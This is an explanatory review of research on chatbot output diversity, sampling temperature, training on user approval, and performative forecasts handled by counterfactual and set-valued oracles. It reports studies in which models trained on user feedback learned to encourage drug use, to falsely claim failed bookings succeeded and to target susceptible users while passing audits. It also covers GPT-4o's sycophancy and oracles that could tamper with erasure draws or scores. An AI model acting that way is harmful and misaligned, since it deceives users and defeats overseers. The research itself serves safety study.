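*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a random draw at every word is enough to make chatbots' answers varied. The study used 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 answers per request from each model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p limit of 90%. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

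In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the same company wrote exactly the same sentence.

Chatbots' answers are somewhat alike, but comparing these scores with scores for unrelated requests exaggerates the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a typical length, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% exceeded 0.8, even at a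 temperature of 2.

It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since ancient Greece. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Xie and Xie do compare ChatGPT's output with human data. They asked it to predict the incomes of 6,041 Americans whose real incomes were on record. Given only age, race and gender, it made predictions that varied much less than the real incomes. Adding people's jobs and past earnings restored much of the variation. The lower variation is weak evidence of sameness, because a good prediction for a group is close to the group's average. Their second test, in which ChatGPT rewrote 2,000 scientific abstracts, is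 more convincing. Its versions were nearly as varied as the originals only when it had the full abstract. In both tests, the variety came mainly from what the user supplied.

### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Raising the temperature would produce other cities, but also nonsense. Language models typically give a few words most of the probability and spread the rest over thousands of others, many of which make no sense in context.

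Suppose one sensible word has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 nonsense words each have a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 1, the model writes nonsense 1% of the time. At 1.5, it does so half the time, and at 2, about 91% of the time. Each nonsense word is still rare, but there are so many that their combined probability becomes large.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found versions of this problem in 14 models. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that it gets worse as answers get longer. In that setting, valid words always rank above invalid ones, and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each word to the next in the ranking. If nearly all answers must be valid, each real choice of word cuts the effective share of valid answers the model uses by about half or more. After ten such choices, the model effectively uses less than a thousandth of the valid answers.

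Training is partly responsible for how narrow the probabilities are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more predictable text more helpful. In the researchers' model of training, this preference changes the probability p of each equally good answer as follows:

new probability is proportional to p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

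Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its original version. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Three equally good answers with chances of 67%, 24% and 9% would then have chances of about 87%, 12% and 2%.

Raters can't be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of one model's poems at each stage of training and found that most of the loss came before the model learned from preferences. The score fell from 45% for the original model to 21% after it learned from example answers, and then to 11% after it learned from preferences.

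### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, needs no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The researchers argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when asked for a set with probabilities, it gives jokes closer to the range in its original training data.

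In creative writing, this increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated how similar pairs of texts were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly finds that asking for many answers with probabilities works about as well as asking for the answers alone, or worse. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the valid ones with a plain request and 87% with a request for probabilities.

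The basic version of verbalized sampling somewhat reduced writing quality, mostly in smaller models. Larger models maintained or improved their quality with versions that asked them to reason first or to continue over several turns. On factual questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, nearly all answers remained correct.

A chatbot that returns a single answer would still need software to draw one from the list. Zhang and colleagues did this when they simulated conversations, either giving each candidate the same chance or using the stated probabilities. For US states, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, so using them would favour the states people write about most.

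Rewording a request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers whose main idea a labelling model could identify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the share of answers with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

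### When default answers become training data

AI outputs can become more alike if later models learn from what earlier models wrote. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model this in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* as a result of users' reasonable choices. Telling an AI exactly what you want takes effort, but a standard answer doesn't quite fit. Users with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. Every text produced with the AI is closer to the average than what its user would have written alone.

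If the next AI trains on these texts, it learns a narrower range of preferences, and users with unusual preferences have to work harder to be understood. Some stop trying, which narrows the training data further. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral".

A toy version, simpler than theirs, shows what randomness could do about it. Suppose people differ in how formal they like their letters, and their preferences have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each prompt conveys its user's preference with a random error of variance s. The AI has learned from earlier letters that formality has a variance of v, so it makes a compromise between the prompt and the average:

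letter = prompt × v / (v + s)

new v = (v / (v + s))² × (1 + s)

If s is 0.25, the variance of the letters falls at first and settles at 0.65. If s is above 1/3, the variance falls to zero, and everyone eventually gets the same letter. The table uses s = 0.5 and compares what happens if the company randomly makes some letters more formal and others less. The error is the average squared difference between the letter users get and the one they wanted.

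| What the next AI learns from | Final variance of letters | Error at first | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI letters | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| AI letters with random changes of variance 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| AI letters with random changes of variance 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Letters people wrote without AI | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Large random changes stop the collapse because they widen the range of letters the next AI sees, so it gives more weight to what users tell it. But they also give the first users noticeably worse letters. Small changes barely help. An archive of human writing works better than random changes of any size, as long as people's tastes stay the same.

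The toy version assumes users never change how much they explain. In Castro and colleagues' model, users can respond to a blander AI by explaining more or by giving up on it, and both responses slow the feedback loop. Making it easier for people to say what they want has the same effect. Noise also wouldn't remove any slant in the default answer, since it only scatters answers around that default.

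An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the concern about training data. They had models write 1,000 maths problems and trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three maths tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the problems were written one at a time, but rose to 37.5% with the most varied set.

### Training a model to be indifferent

Designers could also change what a model learns from ties. When raters can't tell which of two answers is better, the usual training method still requires them to choose, and the model may pick up quirks of the chosen answer. One proposal is to train the model to give both answers equally often. This would even out an earlier version's habits, whereas the usual penalty for moving away from that version only preserves them.

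No single answer can show whether a model is indifferent, so training has to score many answers together. For example, designers could ask the model for a random number from 0 to 99 a thousand times and reward an even spread. If the model had a hidden preference for certain numbers, training would discourage it.

Reward models may score one answer above another when people on average have no preference, and training on those scores can then favour that answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that reward models' scores agreed less well with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality.

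*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) shows that models can learn to randomize better. After 12 models were trained to draw numbers from known probability distributions, most also became more varied in ordinary language. When asked for a random weekday, one model chose Wednesday about 80% of the time before training and about 40% after, which is still far from even. Most other abilities changed little, but the models got worse at school maths problems.

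Indifference is a reasonable goal for metaphors and jokes, where people's reactions largely determine what counts as good. It is dangerous when raters miss real differences. If raters score two sets of medication instructions equally but one has the wrong dose, an indifferent model would give the wrong dose half the time.

### Training on users' approval

More varied metaphors would not help a user whom a chatbot flatters or manipulates. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it made the model too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that may have contributed to the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes weakened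 the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when such training continues for many rounds. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and each round of training made well-rated replies more likely. The simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision or agreement with their politics.

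Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted it to, left out the dangers of risky choices and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

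The safeguards tested were unreliable. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data. In another test, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what this kind of training rewards, but not how often real users would reward it. There is also evidence that flattery starts earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only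 four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, because none of the three models was repeatedly trained on its own users' approval. People do reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But if a company only softens its preference training, its model will probably keep much of the flattery it learned from example answers.

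### Randomness in training and in use

Random sampling helped Williams and colleagues' model learn its tactics. At first, the model hardly ever encouraged a harmful habit. But because it sampled its words at random, some replies were slightly more encouraging than others. Simulated users rated those replies highly, and the next round of training made them more common. Training relied entirely on this random variation to find what users would reward.

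If a manipulative reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any one conversation, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 conversations, and training can then reinforce it. If a lower temperature reduced the one-in-1,000 chance to one in a million, the reply would have only a 0.3% chance of appearing in the same number of conversations.

Lowering the temperature would also hide good answers. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a method for making models' answers more varied, notes that once samples become too alike, a model keeps getting feedback on versions of the same solution and stops improving. Whether this variety helps people depends on the reward, as with exploration in feeds.

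Randomness during use has a different effect from randomness during training. If the finished model gives a susceptible user the manipulative reply 90% of the time, that user still gets about 18 manipulative replies over 20 conversations. If the company trains on these conversations, the distinction disappears, because any random variation users see also becomes training data for the next round.

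Capping each reply's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the original safety-trained model would offer more protection. With a multiple of 10, a manipulative reply that started with a probability of one in 1,000 could never exceed one in 100, however many rounds of training followed.

A loop can also form without any training. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4 rewrote tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging and more toxic, even when GPT-4 had instructions to avoid toxicity. Limits on training wouldn't prevent this, because the model never changed.

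### The slot-machine objection

Some people may worry that unpredictability itself keeps users hooked. Slot machines pay out at random, and psychologists since B. F. Skinner have found that animals press a lever persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. If asking a chatbot to try again occasionally produces a wonderful answer, adding randomness could make the chatbot harder to stop using.

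The slot-machine objection applies only when the quality of the answers varies. Imagine three chatbots whose answers a user would rate 7 out of 10 on average. The first always gives the same answer. The second gives different answers that are all worth 7. The third gives answers worth 4 or 10 with equal probability. Only the third resembles a slot machine. Raising the temperature makes a chatbot more like the third because it mixes bad answers with good ones. Choosing at random among equally good answers makes it more like the second.

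It's hard to build a chatbot exactly like the second, though. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that people often disagreed strongly about which of two answers was better. A user may therefore love one answer and be disappointed by another with the same average rating, so choosing between them at random still carries a small risk.

Heavy use of social media doesn't settle the question either, because feeds combine unpredictable rewards with personalized content, endless scrolling and notifications. Williams and colleagues' simulations don't settle it because each conversation lasted only one or two turns, too few to form a habit. A direct test would give some people a fixed answer and others a random choice from answers they had rated equally, then compare how often each group came back. Until someone runs such a test, designers can reduce the risk by varying the content of answers while keeping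 their quality steady.

### Different answers to the same question

With random answers, people in the same position can get different advice. If two tenants ask a chatbot whether to challenge the same rent increase, and it recommends doing so 70% of the time, they will get conflicting advice 42% of the time. At a temperature near 0, both would get the same advice if they typed the same words, but if that advice was wrong, every tenant who asked would be misadvised. The chatbot could avoid both problems by showing each tenant both options and the case for each.

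Randomness adds errors to answers to factual questions. Suppose a model gives the right year for an event a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among nine wrong years. Sampling from these probabilities would produce a wrong year 10% of the time, while always choosing the most probable year would produce the right one.

| Temperature | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10% |
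| 1.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 50% |

This assumes that the model's most likely answer is correct. If it isn't, a higher temperature makes the right answer more likely, though still less likely than the model's top answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they asked a real model for a short series of random digits. A higher temperature produced a wider range of series, but invalid outputs increased even faster. Asking for several answers at once is safer when a question has many right answers, since nearly all the answers stayed correct in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

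Randomness also makes a chatbot harder to audit. If a user complains about a harmful answer, an investigator who asks the same question may get a harmless one. If the harmful answer appears on average once in 1,000 tries, the investigator would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the result easier to repeat, but the investigator would then be testing the chatbot with different settings from the ones people use.

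A company can reduce this problem by recording the full conversation, the model version, the settings and the random seed, which is the number that determines every draw. It can then replay the answer, although small rounding differences between computers can still change a word. For general audits, the investigator also needs to ask the right questions. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ, and repeating the tests would not have revealed the manipulation because none of the questions came from someone the model had learned to target.

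## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Training a chatbot on accuracy instead of users' approval would remove the reward for flattery, but the chatbot could still be rewarded for influencing people, because a published forecast can make itself come true. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will soon be worthless. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system receives the full reward for accuracy. Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

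### Three accurate answers to one question

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money they invest. If the oracle announces 10%, the chance of success becomes 10%. The same is true of 80% and 90%. With no forecast, the chance is 40%.

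Requiring accuracy doesn't determine which of the three answers the oracle should give, yet the choice largely decides whether the company survives. Rewarding accuracy makes the problem worse. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The table applies this score to Heitzig's formula for how people react.

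| Announced chance | Chance after the announcement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Near-certain events are easier to predict, so forecasts of 0% and 100% get the best scores, even though neither is accurate. Their scores are exactly equal, so training the oracle for a good score does not favor the forecast that saves the company.

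Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the chance that results from announcing it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, that would become the actual chance. But by their formula, the AI gets its best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, after which depositors start one about 95% of the time.

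For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Even a perfectly accurate forecaster could still choose between forecasting a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run, because either forecast could be accurate once announced.

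Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve this either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes a predictor that makes each output as accurate as possible and never uses early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. But in the bank example, a single forecast is enough to cause the run.

Ordinary retraining can also select an outcome, even if the system does not model its own influence. Suppose the oracle first learns from startups that received no forecast, and announces 40%. Of the startups that hear this, 31% succeed, so the retrained oracle announces 31%. The next two forecasts are about 23% and 17%, and later ones eventually settle at 10%. Any first forecast below 80% leads to 10%, and any above 80% leads to 90%.

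### Hiding some of the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use chance to remove the reward for self-fulfilling answers. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer to an automated system.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. This happens rarely, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure event.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
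4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automated system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.

If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is:

reward = I · S(F, o)

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest forecast. The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it cannot raise its reward by influencing readers. It therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

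In the startup example, the chance of success after an erasure is 40% whatever the oracle answered. The average Brier score is 0.40 for an answer of 0%, 0.60 for 100% and 0.24 for 40%. Lower scores are better, so the two extreme forecasts lose their advantage.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased unread, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When people read the forecast, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the erased forecasts, and its error on them fell to zero.

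The network's error persisted on the forecasts people read. A company with a fixed profit of 20 gets a forecast of 20 and then earns 26, so every forecast is 23% below the actual profit. More training can't close this gap, because the network correctly predicts what profit would be without its forecast. A self-consistent forecast for the same company would be 35.

### What the erasures cost

At an erasure rate of 1%, 100,000 questions produce 1,000 training cases, or about 38 per company if the questions are spread evenly over the 26 companies. For an event with a 40% chance, an estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.15 points if the oracle could learn from all 100,000. Raising the rate to 10% would produce 10,000 cases, but one user in ten would get no answer.

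The operators also have to find out what happened in the erased cases. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the draw erases the answer, somebody still has to try the treatment so that the automated system can score the forecast. Operators may want to exempt urgent questions from erasure, but the oracle would then never train on them, and its answers to them would depend on how well it generalized from other questions.

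After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast, and the two oracles together can again influence the outcome.

The system must not be able to influence the random draw that decides whether an answer is erased. Suppose an erased answer earns 1 minus its Brier score (0.76 on average for an honest forecast of 40%) and an answer that people read earns zero. If 1% of answers are erased, the expected reward per question is 0.0076. An oracle that could make erasure certain would earn 100 times as much, far more than it could gain by improving its forecasts. If scores are negative instead, the oracle gains by preventing erasure, because zero is then the better reward.

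A predictable draw is also dangerous. If the oracle knew which answers people would read, it could be accurate only in the unread ones and say anything in the rest, because the reward for an answer that is read is zero regardless of accuracy. The safest arrangement is to make the draw after the answer is final, using a source of randomness the oracle can't observe. The scoring system also needs protection from the oracle, which could otherwise tamper with its score instead of forecasting well.

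*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) takes a different approach to counterfactual oracles. The system plans in a deliberately altered model of the world, then carries out the chosen action in the real one. If the altered model contains no readers, the operators don't have to hide any real answers, but they also lose the unread cases they could have used to check whether the model is right.

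### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Anyone who asks this and reads the answer knows from the start that the premise will be false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes a different situation from the one they are in. In the startup example, the counterfactual oracle forecasts a 40% chance, which falls to 31% once the forecast is announced.

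This is a strong objection to using the number as a prediction, but a founder may still want to know what her company's odds were before she asked. The 40% is a correct answer to that question if the oracle labels it clearly. For events that a forecast can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather, the two questions have the same answer.

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for forecasts so they can act on them. Heitzig wants to stop the oracle from choosing between self-consistent answers. The oracle therefore reports a set of values determined by a fixed rule instead of one number. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted any subset of it as their forecast, including the empty set. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set always exists, and the oracle reports that one.

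The rule builds the set by starting with 40%, the chance if the oracle declines to answer. It adds 31%, the chance if people heard "40%", then the chances if they heard either or both of these numbers, and continues until no new values appear. If the oracle reports an interval, and people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some single value in it, the interval runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated forecasting would reach, so the founder hears "between 10% and 40%".

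This answer omits 80% and 90%, which would also come true. Heitzig's second rule includes every self-consistent value, giving a range of 10% to 90%. The oracle has no choice under either rule, but the designers' choice of rule matters a great deal. In Heitzig's numerical example, a wide range unsettles people and pulls the outcome toward 40%, so the startup's chance of success is about 22% after the first answer and 41% after the second. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

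A small change in the starting point can also greatly change the first rule's interval. If the chance without a forecast were 79%, the interval would run from 10% to 79%, but at 81% it would run from 81% to 90%. Both rules require the oracle to predict how people would react to answers it never gives, and Heitzig acknowledges that real outcomes show only how people react to the answer they hear.

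### Drawing one answer at random

A lottery among the self-consistent answers is a simpler way to take the choice away from the oracle. Suppose 900 founders are in the same position, and each hears 10%, 80% or 90% with equal probability. About 300 hear each answer, and about 30, 240 and 270 of them succeed, respectively, so every forecast is accurate.

The lottery still has large effects on people. It raises the number of successes from 360 without forecasts to 540, but the draw cuts the chances of the 300 founders who hear "10%" from 40% to 10%. Heitzig's rules would treat all 900 alike. The designers also have to set the odds. If they left out 80% because a small error there would grow with each new forecast, the expected number of successes would fall to 450.

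Readers might also react differently if they knew the forecast was drawn at random. An investor who learns this about a "90%" forecast may ignore it, and the forecast would then no longer come true. The designers could keep the draw secret, but that would mislead investors about what the number means. They could instead look for answers that stay self-consistent even when everyone knows about the draw. Publishing a range doesn't require secrecy.

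### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the incentive through training instead of random erasure. The predictor would learn from a fixed set of data and approximate the probabilities this data supports. Nothing in its training may reward or select it for the consequences of its answers. Developers could not even choose between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts had come true.

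The predictor can still estimate how people will react to a forecast. It treats the published number as an outside intervention in the world, and has to answer questions such as how likely success would be if someone announced 80%. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies:

q = the predicted chance of the event if someone publishes q

If several values qualify, the scaffold picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none does, it can pick the value that comes closest. According to Heitzig, one criterion Bengio and colleagues offer is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which in the bank example would mean announcing 10%. This deliberately uses the forecast's influence, but people set the criterion in advance and can object to it. Heitzig proposes the set-valued rule as an alternative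 that involves no such judgement.

This design avoids the main drawback of erasures, since every user can get an answer. Its guarantee is less direct than that of the counterfactual oracle, which gets no reward from answers that people read, whatever kind of system it is. Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar accuracy and that training doesn't make them much more common. They argue for both assumptions but have not measured them in a working system. They also describe requirements for preparing the training data but don't give a complete algorithm.

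A slower feedback loop also remains. Outcomes that follow published forecasts can't affect the current predictor, but they can enter the data for a later one. If the scaffold always announced 10% to startups like the founder's, the later predictor would have many records of failure after "10%" and none of what happens after "90%". Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small test cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. Varying the forecasts at random in these tests would supply the missing records, though some participants would receive misleading numbers.

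### Forecasts for each possible decision

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a different question. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No forecast can then be right, because a figure above 50% leads to few cases and a lower figure leads to many.

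A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each possible decision, here many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions are correct whatever the officials do, so the forecaster doesn't need erasures or a choice between self-consistent answers. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. It would fail if people who heard that distancing works became careless about masks.

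Conditional forecasts create a new incentive problem, because people see the result of only one decision. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the first option succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%, and the decision maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims the first option succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks the second. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's score improves to 0.19, and nobody tests the false claim.

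The same problem affects decision markets, where several experts forecast the result of each option before someone chooses one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire one of two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, so an honest expert earns nothing if the manager hires B. By making B look worse than A, the expert can get A hired and be paid for improving the forecast for A.

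Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The market then divides the payment for the chosen option by the probability that it would be chosen, a form of inverse-probability weighting. In the table, the dishonest expert puts B's chance at 65%. Payments follow a standard quadratic score at $1,000 a point, and the figures are averages.

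| Hiring rule | Payment | Honest expert | Dishonest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hire the favourite | Ordinary score | $0 | $20 |
| Hire the other developer 10% of the time | Ordinary score | $2 | $13.50 |
| Hire the other developer 10% of the time | Score divided by the chance | $20 | −$25 |

Randomness alone isn't enough, as the second row shows. Dividing by the chance makes honesty pay because the expert can no longer gain by changing that chance. If option a has probability d(a) and its forecast earns an average score of s(a), the expected payment is:

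Σ d(a) · s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a)

The probabilities cancel out, so the expert does best by being honest about every option. If an option has no chance of being chosen, payments cannot depend on its result. Two experts who disagree only about that option would then expect the same payment for any report, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly better for both.

### The price of honest advice

In this example, the manager hires the worse developer, A, 10% of the time, which lowers the chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. Hiring A less often would shrink this drop but make the payments more extreme. With a 10% chance of hiring A, the manager could owe up to $7,200 for improvements to the forecast about A, and with a 1% chance, up to $72,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit as the chance approaches zero. Their result also assumes that experts care only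 about their average payment, and many people would dislike a contract that rarely pays but sometimes costs them thousands of dollars.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having experts forecast a proxy, then choosing the best option without a lottery. To score every expert, the manager must be able to observe the proxy whichever option is chosen. The quality of the decision then depends on how well the proxy stands in for the real outcome.

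The manager could also ask a single expert to recommend an option. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that, without randomness, a suitable payment can make the expert name the option the manager would prefer. But the manager gets no reliable forecasts of what the other options would have achieved.

A decision maker who can pursue two options can keep the preferred one and pick the other at random for comparison. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a funder who asks an oracle which research project is most likely to succeed. The funder supports that project and another drawn at random from the list of candidates, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. This costs the funder an extra grant.

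Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to score conditional forecasts without a lottery. One scores the forecaster by how well the decision turns out. This aligns the forecaster's incentives with the decision maker's, but it also gives an AI forecaster a direct stake in the outcome, which Bengio and colleagues' design rules out. If the measure of success is a flawed proxy, the forecaster has an incentive to exploit it.

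Their other method estimates how unpredictable the outcome is by observing several similar cases, then subtracts this estimate from the score, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering people toward predictable outcomes. In the example with success rates of 50% and 25%, the forecaster now earns the same average score whether it is honest or falsely claims 20%. The lie still carries no penalty because nobody tries the first option. To penalize it, the decision maker would again have to give every option some chance of being chosen.
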